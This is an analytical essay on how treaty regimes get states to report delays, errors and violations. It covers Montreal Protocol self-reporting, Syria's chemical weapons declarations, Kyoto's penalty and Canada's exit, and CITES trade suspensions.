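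Even Israel reported its breach only after it had happened. In November 2023, during the war, the government lifted its import limits on HCFCs for defence and life-saving medical uses. It could have predicted then that it would exceed its 2024 limit. It told the secretariat on 30 September 2025, the last day for reporting its 2024 data, when the secretariat would have seen the excess in the data anyway. In the plan it filed in March 2026, Israel promised to keep within its limit for 2025, a year that was already over. It consumed 0.47 tonnes that year, far below the limit, so the breach was short, but the other parties had no chance to help or object while it was happening.

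Israel may have benefited from filing its data later. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines filed its 2024 data in February 2025, almost eight months before Israel, and the parties declared it in non-compliance that November. Israel filed too late to prepare a plan before the committee met, so the parties will consider its case a year later. The committee did not intend to reward late filing, but a government deciding when to report its own non-compliance might take this delay into account.

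States have a stronger reason not to use paragraph 4 early. In a review of the previous ten years, which the committee discussed in July 2025, the secretariat found that when a state said it would be unable to comply, the committee had chosen to return to the matter only if a breach followed. The secretariat suggested that acting on such notices sooner would get help to states earlier and encourage them to be more open about their difficulties.

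This is a marked change from 1995, when the committee took up five cases before the deadline had passed. The change makes the low number of self-reports hard to interpret, because states may be unwilling to admit problems or may have learned that reporting a problem early achieves nothing. The only way to find out would be to act on the next few early notices and see whether more arrive.

In autumn 2025, one committee member asked whether the Multilateral Fund and the agencies that run its projects could also give the committee early warning, since countries in difficulty often disclose their problems first in reports to those bodies. The committee could then learn of a problem even if the government was unwilling to report it. But governments might become less frank with the people helping them, so the committee would need to treat an alert as a reason to offer help.

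### Changing the figures

A state that appears to exceed its limit can also argue that the numbers are wrong. By July 2026, eight countries that had appeared to exceed their limits for 2024 were in compliance, six after sending corrected data and two after obtaining revised baselines, the past consumption figures from which the treaty calculates their limits.

Many such corrections are surely honest. HFCs often come in blends, whose components are easy to count twice. Zambia first blamed a typing error and lowered its figure from about 1.17 million tonnes to 858,000, which was still too high. In March 2026 it reported that it had counted both some blends and their ingredients, and its new total was within the limit. Zambia said it had checked the new data against its tax authority's import records and its statistics agency's data, and the committee closed the case.

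Baseline changes need more caution because they can raise a country's limit for every later year. The committee asks for documents such as invoices and customs records, and it refuses some requests. In the ten years the secretariat reviewed, the committee approved only two of twelve requests to change HFC baselines. Armenia's request for a 56 percent increase had failed at four successive meetings by the end of 2025, and the committee is now waiting for an independent verification of Armenia's data. Some requests are for a lower baseline. Belize asked for one 67 percent lower after finding that it had converted units incorrectly.

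Mali asked for a 273.5 percent increase in its baseline, supported only by signed declarations from importers. It said that conflict since 2012 had made better records unavailable. The committee asked for more evidence by September 2026. The new baseline would be about 1.49 million tonnes on Mali's figures, but Mali reported 1.77 million for 2024. Even if the committee accepted the whole request, Mali would still have exceeded its limit by almost a fifth and would need a plan of action. The committee could reasonably ask for both the evidence and the plan now.

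### Gases that no government reports

A procedure that starts from governments' own figures cannot detect production that governments don't know about or choose to hide. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a gas that every country should have stopped making by then. In response, the secretariat produced a paper in 2019 on illegal production, illegal trade and possible gaps in the non-compliance procedure.

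Progress since then has been slow. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) recounts several years of discussions and a 2023 workshop. The resulting decisions mainly concern sharing information about illegal trade and filling gaps in atmospheric monitoring. The agency is a campaign group that investigates smuggling, so it has an interest in stronger controls, but its account of the weak points draws heavily on the secretariat's papers.

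Licensing is one of those weak points. Parties must license imports and exports of controlled gases and tell the secretariat that they have a system for doing so. By July 2026, 167 of the 173 parties bound by the HFC rules had done this. But of the 100 licensing systems the secretariat examined, only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, which the treaty demands, and only 25 were fully electronic and linked to customs. A government can therefore meet its reporting duty with a system that would miss a good deal of smuggling. The agency wants minimum standards and periodic outside reviews. In 2025, one committee member suggested a more modest measure, a checklist of features that each country would report on when it sets up a system.

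Atmospheric monitoring is more promising for detecting secret production because it does not rely on paperwork. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund's executive committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects. Air measurements can show that someone is releasing a banned gas and roughly where, but the Implementation Committee would still need a government to find the factory. Smuggling is harder for the Implementation Committee to address, because the secretariat considers illegal trade a breach of national law but not in itself a breach of the treaty.

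The committee's workload has grown, partly because HFC limits took effect for most developing countries in 2024. In July 2025 it needed a two-day meeting for the first time in ten years, and it has needed one each time since. Five of its ten seats for 2026 were empty until an extraordinary meeting of the parties filled them in July 2026. The parties have begun to discuss whether the treaty's current operations are viable, and the secretariat expects them to examine how the committee meets. Fewer or shorter meetings would save money, but a state that gave notice just after a meeting could wait up to a year for an answer.

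## Getting reports that are early, complete and true

Israel reported its breach to the ozone secretariat on the last possible day, almost two years after it could have predicted the breach, and lost nothing by waiting. A government that is running late usually knows before anyone else does. Whether it says so depends largely on whether it expects to lose more by speaking or by keeping quiet.

### What early notice has to be worth

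Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the basic comparison between reporting a violation and staying silent in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a party that breaks a rule and stays silent has a 20 percent chance of being caught and penalized 100. Its expected loss is 20, so it will report itself only if any reduced penalty, the paperwork and the embarrassment together amount to less than that.

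The main result is that a regulator can set the total penalty for self-reporting just below 20 with almost no loss of deterrence, because anyone thinking of breaking the rule still expects a penalty of about 20. The regulator also no longer has to look for those who come forward, and a party that dislikes risk prefers a certain 19 to a one-in-five chance of 100. But the discount has to be large. If the regulator takes only 10 percent off for reporting, nobody will report, because a certain 90 is far worse than a one-in-five chance of 100.

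A missed deadline is a different problem because the other parties will almost certainly notice it on the day, so the late state is mainly choosing when to tell them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that missing the deadline does the state 100 units of harm, and each year of advance notice adds another 10 through questions, press coverage and pressure at meetings. A state that gives three years' notice suffers 130 units of harm, while one that waits suffers 100. Certain detection therefore gives it no reason to speak early. The other parties will hear three years ahead only if they make early notice worth more than 30 units to the state, through aid or a milder response when the deadline passes.

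A promise of a milder response is worth less in advance because the state benefits only if it is late. If the state thinks it has a 60 percent chance of being late, the promise must be worth 50 to offset a loss of 30 from giving notice. If the responsible minister also has an even chance of losing office in an election just before the deadline, the promise must be worth 100 to the minister, and even forgiving the delay entirely would leave the minister no better off for speaking. Aid that arrives soon after the notice avoids this problem because it does not depend on what happens years later. It would also help if a state could say "we may be late" without having to answer the full set of questions.

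The early ozone cases fit this reasoning fairly well. Victor found that the affected states themselves had raised every phase-out problem that reached the Implementation Committee up to the end of 1995. Most of them wanted help or leniency. Poland asked to import extra CFCs in 1994 and 1995, but the committee refused. Lithuania asked for a five-year delay. Russia and Ukraine forecast that they would miss the 1994 ban on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, and said they would need money, access to halon reserves or lenient treatment.

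The committee also made it easier for states to come forward. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed about half of the $119 million in overdue contributions to the Multilateral Fund, but nobody raised the debt when the three states came to discuss their late phase-outs. Victor thought that questions about it might have deterred them from coming. Leaving the debt aside was a concession, since the fund needed the money, but states will volunteer less if every admission leads to an inquiry into something else.

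### Who files

Annual reports are a simpler test of these incentives, because every member owes one and anyone can count them.

| Yearly report | Filed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, data for 2022, by 20 October 2023 | 189 of 198 | 95% |
| Mine Ban Convention, reports due in 2025 | 79 of 163 | 48% |
| – states with land left to clear | 26 of 34 | 76% |
| – all other states | 53 of 129 | 41% |
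| Biological Weapons Convention, early 2020s | Varies by year | Roughly half |

The ozone figures come from UNEP, which also recorded that 175 parties had met the 30 September deadline and that all 198 had reported for every year up to 2021. The mine figures come from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025). The split between the two groups comes from matching that report's list of filers against its list of states still clearing land.

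The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information each year through "confidence-building measures", which now cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease. In most years since, fewer than half of the members have taken part.

The overall mine figure overstates the problem. Forty-nine states have no duty left except to report. Antigua and Barbuda last filed in 2000 and Barbados in 2003, and neither is likely to be hiding a minefield. The eight missing reports from states that are still clearing land matter more. They were due from Burkina Faso, Cyprus, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Niger, Nigeria and Palestine.

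Four of those eight (Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Nigeria) filed extension requests the same year. A request takes far more work than an annual report and reveals much more about a programme, so these governments were evidently able to report and not determined to hide information. But the request got them a new deadline, while an annual report would have brought them no benefit.

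Reminders and simple forms do not seem to be enough. In 2025 a group of five states wrote to all the convention's members six weeks before the April deadline, pointed them to an online form and held a workshop on how to fill it in, according to the Committee on Cooperative Compliance's *Preliminary Observations* (2025). By 1 June, more than half of all members had still not filed, including 12 of the 34 states with land to clear. Without the letters, even fewer might have filed.

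The ozone treaty once had the same trouble, and in 1995 about half of its parties had not reported their data for 1993. Victor's account of those years is the best evidence on what improves reporting, because the committee tried two methods and he tracked the results of each.

One approach was to question the worst offenders in person. In 1993 the committee invited nine countries to explain why they had persistently failed to send their baseline data. Six came, and five brought the data or had sent it shortly before. In 1994 it invited seven, of which five came and three had just filed. (Victor's summary counts four cases of non-cooperation, though his detailed account lists five absences.) Half of the 16 invitations were therefore followed by data, but some of these countries were already gathering it and might have filed anyway. Only two of the countries questioned in 1993 needed a second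 invitation. Victor thought the invitation probably helped by setting a deadline that officials had to meet.

Declaring a state in non-compliance can still prompt it to report. In 2022 the parties declared Afghanistan in non-compliance for not reporting its 2021 data. With help from a UN agency, Afghanistan sent its 2021 and 2022 figures on 19 October 2023, one day before the committee met.

The other method was money, which Victor judged much more effective for developing countries. The Multilateral Fund paid for the surveys that produced the data, and in 1994 the parties decided to cut off countries that took the money and still did not report a baseline. Mauritania filed within days after the committee made a related threat, recommending that it lose its status as a developing country under the treaty and with it any claim on the fund.

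Funding depended on reporting baseline data, but not yearly data. By 1995 every developing country with a long-standing funded programme had reported its baseline, while yearly data stayed, in Victor's words, "chronically late and incomplete". The comparison is imperfect because a baseline is reported only once, but it suggests that money made a difference. The nine countries whose data were still missing in October 2023 included Belgium, Croatia, Iceland, Portugal and Spain, which could have compiled the figures but were not eligible for the fund.

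The content of the reports probably matters as well. An ozone report lists the quantities of gases a country makes, imports and exports, and its government needs those figures anyway to run import quotas. A report on biodefence laboratories can embarrass a government or help an enemy, and no committee asks questions if the government never submits it.

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, a compliance committee takes up missing reports without waiting for a complaint, but it cannot impose penalties. C2ES, an American climate policy institute, says the committee found 208 failures in 2025, of which about 59 were still pending in August 2026. C2ES writes of 208 "Parties", but the agreement has fewer than 200, so the number must refer to cases. If most of the other 149 cases closed because the report arrived, as seems likely, then asking for reports is quite effective even without money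 or threats. But climate reports are mostly late because states lack staff and time, so these may have been fairly easy cases.

### Checking the figures

A complete set of reports could still be wrong. Victor noted that the ozone committee and secretariat concentrated on missing data and did very little about inaccurate data. Any party could formally challenge another party's figures, but by the end of 1995 none had.

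There were grounds for suspicion. That year, five developing countries' figures put them above the limit on consumption per head for receiving aid and extra time. Two then changed their figures and dropped back below it. Kuwait said its halon data contained a typographical error, and Lebanon disputed the population estimate. The committee advised the secretariat to use Lebanon's own count, although it differed significantly from the United Nations' figure. Both governments may have been right. But governments quickly correct errors that cost them money and have little reason to look for errors in their favour.

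Comparing records is the easiest check. Every legal shipment of a controlled gas should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's data, so the secretariat can look for shipments that only one side reported. North Korea's apparent imports stand out this way. Developing countries also send separate figures to the Multilateral Fund. In 2023 the fund's staff compared the two sets and found a few cases of wrong quantities or substances, which the countries corrected. Many mismatches are innocent, because countries are supposed to report blended gases to the fund as blends but under the treaty by ingredient. Comparison is also less reliable when both figures come from the same ministry, which can repeat a mistake or a deliberately false figure in both reports.

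Inspectors provide a much stronger check, but mainly on what a state has already declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

Outside monitors have no right of entry, but they can talk to deminers, villagers and soldiers. The Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists nine states that either released no land in 2024 or did not report on land release. Four of them (Argentina, Chad, Guinea-Bissau and Sudan) are on the treaty's list of states that filed a report in 2025. Their reports may have arrived after the Monitor's researchers had finished counting. If not, these states either had no progress to report or left out the key figure, the amount of land released.

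Monitors also depend on the reports they are supposed to check. Mine Action Review draws on states' official reports and their statements at meetings, among other sources. In its *SRAAP Results of 2025 monitoring relating to survey and clearance*, it describes its assessment as based on the best available information and invites states to comment. Comparing states' reports and statements makes it good at noticing when a government contradicts itself from one year to the next. But if a government has consistently misreported an area that no outsider can reach, the monitor may well repeat the error.

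Outside monitors are most valuable for finding conduct that no government would volunteer. In January 2023 Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian forces had apparently fired thousands of anti-personnel mines around the city of Izium. The Committee on Cooperative Compliance asked Ukraine about the report. Ukraine answered in March 2023 that it had no information confirming the claim, and in April 2024 that it had found no evidence of a breach. Two months later it told the other parties that prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation. In June 2025 the committee had no findings from that investigation to report, and wrote that it appreciated Ukraine's engagement. Human Rights Watch (2026) said in its summary of the Landmine Monitor for 2026 that Ukraine had since acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines.

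Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign that publishes the Monitor, and both groups want to keep the ban. Even so, member states relying only on Ukraine's answers would have learned very little.

Of the 162 states now bound by the convention, 157 report that they hold no stockpiled mines. The other parties mostly have to trust these reports. Yemen shows the risk. It had long ago reported destroying its entire stockpile, but in November 2013 it confirmed that its Republican Guard had laid mines near Sana'a in 2011. The government that admitted this took office after the mines were laid. Yemen has never fully explained where the mines came from.

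### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes. A few weeks earlier, a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, had killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed in 2014 and destroyed. Inspectors later confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. The programme therefore succeeded in eliminating what Syria had declared.

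Syria's declaration was false. OPCW investigators later established that the Syrian government had kept using sarin and chlorine. From 2014 a special team questioned Syria about gaps in its account, and Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times over the following years without giving a true account. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), only seven of the 26 issues the team raised had been resolved by March 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

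In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still held and settle the open questions. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights.

Syria filed regularly, but that did not show that its reports were complete or true. By February 2026 it had sent the OPCW 137 monthly progress reports, well over 100 of them under Bashar al-Assad, whose government fell in December 2024. It was also one of the three countries that filed their ozone data when the Implementation Committee called them in 1994. The new government has cooperated far more, but it was late with its monthly report in March 2026.

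Kaplow and Shavell's comparison explains most of this. Inspectors had little chance of finding weapons in places the government had never named. Reporting the weapons would have meant giving them up, admitting to a false declaration and supplying evidence for prosecutions over their use. No reduction in penalty that the other members could decently offer would have made reporting the less damaging choice for the government.

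The change of government gave Syria an incentive to report its weapons rather than conceal them. The new authorities could present them as the previous government's crime, and they stood to gain foreign support and the return of Syria's rights. They let OPCW teams visit sites from March 2025, handed over documents and made former weapons experts available for interview. The OPCW had information about more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared. A year later, its teams had visited more than 20 and thought that at least four might need declaring.

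The large discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors working with Syrian support found dozens of undeclared weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW spoke of more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with sarin ingredients and mixing equipment. The weapons included a type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia, Assad's former ally, was unconvinced, and its delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

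In June Syria filed three amendments, which added a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. Asaad al-Shaibani, the foreign minister, later said that his government had taken "the initiative to correct the declaration we inherited", as quoted in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. That somewhat overstates the government's initiative, because the inspectors' find came before the amendments, though they could not have made it without the government's help. The difference between a self-report and an assisted discovery probably matters less than that both happened within eighteen months of the first visits.

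The members rewarded this quickly. In 2021 they had said Syria would regain its rights only after doing everything they had asked. In November 2025 they let the Council take partial progress into account, and in July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. In August inspectors watched 42 empty aerial bombs being destroyed, the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. Defence24 reported that 19 issues were still open at that point.

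The new government is willing to report, but its record is still incomplete because it does not know everything its predecessor hid. Al-Shaibani blamed landmines, damaged sites and records that Assad's officials had concealed or destroyed. In January 2026 OPCW staff visited a site near Aleppo from which 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The inspectors left the country in March because of fighting in the region.

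The documents will take time too, because staff must register and analyse every page. Syria had given the OPCW about 50,000 pages by March 2026. By November the total had passed 100,000, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new head, told the members on 24 November that a team had found more equipment earlier that month, probably connected with making or using chemical weapons. In October she had called securing the most worrying sites "the most urgent priority", according to the Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

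### What states will volunteer

How far to rely on a self-report depends on what it is about.

| Subject of the report | Why a state would disclose it | Why it might not | Who else can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay against a fixed deadline | It may get more time or aid | Years of extra questions | Everyone, once the date arrives |
| Cost and lack of capacity | It may get aid | Pride, or too few staff to write the report | Donors and contractors |
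| Amount of work left | It helps to justify a request | New finds make past progress look poor | Surveyors and outside monitors |
| Concealed weapons or forbidden use | Almost no reason, for the government responsible | Prosecution, penalties, loss of the weapons | Inspectors with free access, witnesses, a later government |

Self-reports are most useful for information about delay, cost and lack of capacity. A late state has something to gain by describing its difficulties, and others can eventually check the description. The likely error is exaggeration, because a larger problem can justify more money or a later date, so reviewers should focus on checking the amounts claimed. They should also expect the states with the least capacity to be the worst at describing what they lack. For example, OPCW staff wrote the list of equipment, expertise and training that Syria needed, and Syria's written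 contribution was still outstanding in March 2026.

A state's reports are a poor guide to whether it is concealing weapons, even when it has been open about delays. The United States' candour about destroying its stockpile late is evidence about its schedule, but the declared stockpile still needed separate checking, as any state's does. Clean annual forms also need separate checking when a government has never let anyone look beyond what it reports.

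Members should treat a state that corrects its declaration more leniently than one that files a false one. Albania reported a stockpile it had discovered on its own territory, Yemen admitted what an earlier government's troops had done, and Syria amended a declaration it had inherited. In each case, officials could have left the old figures alone. If members punished corrections as severely as false declarations, a government that discovered a forgotten stockpile would have good reason to hide it.

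## Review meetings, penalties and withdrawal

Forgiving a government that corrects its own figures makes sense if the government wants to comply. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about how many late states want to comply, and therefore about whether other governments should rely on review meetings or penalties.

### The case for management

The managerial view owes much to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993). They doubted that anyone could measure how often states keep their treaties, and did not claim to have done so. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a compliance rate. Chayes and Chayes thought it more useful to assume that states generally try to comply, because that draws attention to the tools governments use in practice.

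"On Compliance", a 1993 paper by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, gives several reasons to assume that states generally intend to keep their treaty commitments. Officials are busy, and following an existing rule takes less effort than recalculating its costs and benefits every year. States join treaties by consent, usually after long bargaining among their own ministries and with other governments, so the treaty tends to reflect their interests. Officials also generally feel obliged to obey the law, and anyone who proposes breaking it openly has to persuade their colleagues.

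They identified three common causes of breaches: unclear rules, lack of capacity and the time that large changes take. Of these, capacity matters most for deadlines. Any government can comply with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Even rich governments find it hard to control what companies do. American and West German suppliers, for example, contributed to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme despite both countries' export controls.

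Chayes and Chayes also argued that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance. They compared this to American highways, where drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police mostly leave them alone. The acceptable level depends on how much the other members have staked on the rule.

Their best example is a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, and this one was about 700 kilometres from the border. The United States raised the matter for years, sometimes at the highest level, and linked it to progress on new arms agreements. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. Supporters of enforcement can also cite this case, since holding back new agreements is a kind of penalty.

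Late mine clearance fits the managerial account well. A government that leaves its farmland mined saves money, but it mostly endangers its own people. It has little reason to cheat, so threatening it would probably achieve less than helping it.

### The case for enforcement

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly keep their treaties but denied that this shows penalties to be unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a district that has cut nothing. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that an orchestra that rarely rehearses will choose easier music, just as states may comply without penalties because their treaties require little of them.

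States choose which treaties to join, and if they know that nobody will enforce a demanding promise, they may make an easy one and keep it. Downs and colleagues therefore asked how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a treaty is shallow, a high compliance rate is little evidence that it changed what states did.

A model of two countries that would each charge 100 percent tariffs without an agreement illustrates why deeper agreements need stronger punishment. As the agreed tariff cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. If one country cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. With the payoffs assumed in the model, even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain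 a cut of more than about 37 percent.

A penalty deters a state only if the state would lose at least as much from the penalty as it would gain from the violation, regardless of the harm to others. If a state saves $50 million by finishing late, a $10 million fine will not deter it, even if the delay does only $5 million of damage.

Downs and colleagues drew some of their strongest evidence from oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive. Better information explains part of the improvement, because an inspector can see a tank far more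 easily than a discharge at night. Downs and colleagues accepted this but thought that inspection without the threat of detention would have failed.

In trade, too, enforcement became stronger as commitments deepened. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the accused country could block a ruling against it, and members used formal sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation close to automatic.

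The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Chayes and Chayes agreed that governments consider their own ability to comply while they negotiate, which may make the treaty looser. They considered a loose treaty a reasonable start, because members could tighten it as they gained experience. Downs and colleagues conceded that some deep arms agreements had little enforcement, and that new technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than dispute resolution or enforcement. The two sides mainly disagree about whether members can keep tightening a treaty without adding penalties.

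The Montreal Protocol partly supports the managerial side on this point. Downs and colleagues cited 1994 studies finding that the early treaty mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Since then, the parties have ended legal production of CFCs and added two more families of gases, mainly through funding and supervised plans. But they also limited Russia's exports and restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, so they did not rely on management alone.

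The orchestra argument also weakens some of the good news about disarmament deadlines. American law required the United States to destroy its chemical weapons regardless of the convention, so its finishing is only modest evidence of the treaty's strength. Most countries with minefields would also want to clear them anyway, though perhaps more slowly. The demanding part of the Mine Ban Convention is the promise never to use mines again, and for years keeping it required very little of most members.

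### What a review meeting can do

Members of a review meeting can question a plan before a breach occurs, while there is still time to change it, as the mine ban committee did with Angola's plan. They can also put a government's promise on record. The promise may outlast the minister who made it, and officials who want to keep it can cite it when they argue with their finance ministry.

Review meetings have the most influence when funding depends on their approval, as it did for Russia's ozone projects. Withholding the money would also have been partly a penalty, but one that Russia could avoid by submitting a better plan.

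Peer pressure is harder to measure. The favourable assessments of mine clearance plans suggest that governments with similar problems judge each other leniently.

Meetings that work by consensus also struggle when two members disagree about facts. In December 2025 the parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention discussed incidents in which landmines had injured Thai soldiers near the Cambodian border. Thailand and Cambodia both attended. According to the final report, the parties took note of a report by their president and of the two countries' views, but recorded no finding about who had laid the mines.

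Even a clear request achieves little if nobody follows it up. When updated mine clearance plans were missing in 2025, the parties could have named the governments that owed them and asked each for a submission date. They would not have needed a penalty or new powers to do this.

### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol is a useful test of penalties because its members set theirs by formula. Industrial countries accepted a limit on their total greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012, which they could exceed by buying credits from countries that emitted less. The parties adopted the compliance procedure in 2005 (the decision is in UNEP's *Compliance-Related Texts and Decisions of Selected Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). If a country still had too few credits after a final period for buying them, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of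 excess, and would have to submit a plan and stop selling credits.

The extra 0.3 tonnes worked like interest. For a country that emitted a tonne too much and made up for it about five years later, the rate would be roughly 5 percent a year. That is mild, but it would be enough to discourage a government from delaying cheap cuts for no reason.

Canada's limit was 6 percent below its 1990 emissions. The calculation below uses rounded figures from its national emissions inventories and leaves out forests and farmland.

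| Canada, 2008 to 2012 | Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| Limit for the five years | 2,790 |
| Reported emissions | 3,520 |
| Excess | 730 |
| Deduction from the next allowance (730 × 1.3) | 950 |

The deduction equals about sixteen months of Canada's emissions. Spread over the eight years of Kyoto's second period, it would have been almost 120 million tonnes a year, or about a sixth of Canada's annual emissions.

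Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before it could be penalised for missing its emissions target. Its ministers had said openly since 2006 that it would miss the target, so the other parties had years of warning. The government gave formal notice of withdrawal in December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, on 15 December 2012. That was about two weeks before the commitment period ended and long before anyone would have compared Canada's emissions with its credits, so nobody ever formally found that it had exceeded its limit.

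The penalty had another weakness, which would have mattered even if Canada had stayed. It reduced a country's future allowance, but each country had to agree to its own future limit, so a country facing a deduction could demand a larger allowance to offset it or refuse a new limit altogether. Canada had already said it would not take one. The procedure's legal force was also doubtful, because Kyoto required an amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, and the parties had adopted this one by an ordinary decision.

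Canada had reasons to leave besides the penalty. The United States, its largest trading partner, had never joined, and the government disliked the treaty for reasons that went well beyond the deduction. The penalty failed to keep Canada in the treaty or make it comply. At an assumed price of $10 a credit, covering the excess would have cost $7.3 billion, while leaving cost nothing under the treaty.

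The countries that kept their targets to the end all met them on paper, some by buying credits. This does not show that the threat of penalties worked on all of them. Russia and Ukraine would have complied without any penalty, because the collapse of their industries after 1990 had left them far below their limits.

### Trade suspensions under CITES

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) has a penalty that is harder to avoid. Its members control trade in listed plants and animals through permits. If a state persistently breaks the rules, the other members can recommend that everyone suspend trade with it in some or all listed species. The treaty provides only for "recommendations" and does not mention sanctions, but members have built up the practice since the 1980s.

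John Scanlon, a former head of the CITES secretariat, describes a process that starts with special reports and a compliance plan, with trade suspension as a last resort. States can face suspension for failing to file annual trade reports, or for weak laws or uncontrolled exports. A missing report can therefore cost a state export income, whereas states that never file under the Mine Ban Convention lose nothing.

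This penalty suits its treaty much better than Kyoto's did. A suspension can start promptly and end when the state complies. Importing countries enforce it at their own borders, so the offender does not have to cooperate. It also directly reduces the trade that worries the members.

Leaving CITES does not protect a state from trade suspensions either. *Enforcing CITES* (Sand, 2013) reports that members had used them against at least 43 states by 2013, including some outside the treaty. A state that left would still need its trading partners to accept its exports. Similarly, a port could detain a tanker whatever its owner's government thought of the rules. Canada could avoid Kyoto's penalty by withdrawing only because that penalty applied to members alone.

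The figures on what happened after suspensions are much weaker. In early 2023, Voigt and Scanlon counted 31 suspensions in force. If each applied to a different state, at least 12 of Sand's 43 states must have had theirs lifted. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 31 may be newer cases. It can't be treated as a success rate, though, because the members may have lifted some suspensions without full compliance.

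Voigt and Scanlon judged that the procedure had greatly sped up compliance, partly because of the threat of sanctions. They know the field well, although Scanlon helped run the system he was assessing. But they also reported that, fifty years after governments signed the treaty, close to half the parties still lacked laws that fully met its requirements. A proper test would compare how quickly suspended states changed their laws with how quickly similar states did after only a warning.

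All 31 suspensions applied to developing states. That may be partly because the states with both weak laws and large wildlife exports tend to be developing ones. It also fits the managerial complaint that sanctions mostly work against poor and politically weak countries. Losing export income does not make a government better able to afford drafting laws and training customs officers, though it may persuade ministers to find the money.

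Members have been using the procedure more widely. Almost 20 countries faced possible compliance measures at a committee meeting in November 2023, up from a handful at earlier meetings, according to TRAFFIC's *How is CITES sharpening its teeth for better compliance*. They included the United Kingdom, over its trade in peregrine falcons. Scanlon thought some of these cases rested on unclear facts and skipped the supportive early steps. The committee spent so long on compliance that it dropped about 20 other items from its agenda.

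He also warned that governments might stop inviting the secretariat to visit. Much of the evidence in these cases comes from such visits, so using penalties too readily could leave members with less information. A committee can reduce this risk by promising not to suspend trade over a problem the state itself disclosed, as long as the state keeps to an agreed plan.

### Leaving instead of asking for relief

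No state withdrew from the Mine Ban Convention in its first 26 years in force. In the summer of 2025, five members that border Russia gave notice that they would leave, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty.

The dates of notice come from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's final report. The treaty sets a six-month wait before a withdrawal takes effect. The plans come from the latest Landmine Monitor, as reported by Human Rights Watch and The National (2026).

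| State | Notice | Status | Plans reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | Left December 2025 | None listed |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | Left December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire mines |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | Left December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | Left January 2026 | To begin producing one million mines in 2028 |
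| Poland | 20 August 2025 | Left February 2026 | To buy almost 15 million from its own manufacturers |
| Ukraine | 18 July 2025 (suspension) | Still bound | Already producing and using mines |

The five states withdrew because they had decided they might need mines against Russia, which never joined the treaty, so extra time to finish a task would not have kept them in. The other parties could only note the withdrawals "with regret" and record that the five had promised to keep respecting humanitarian law and supporting mine clearance.

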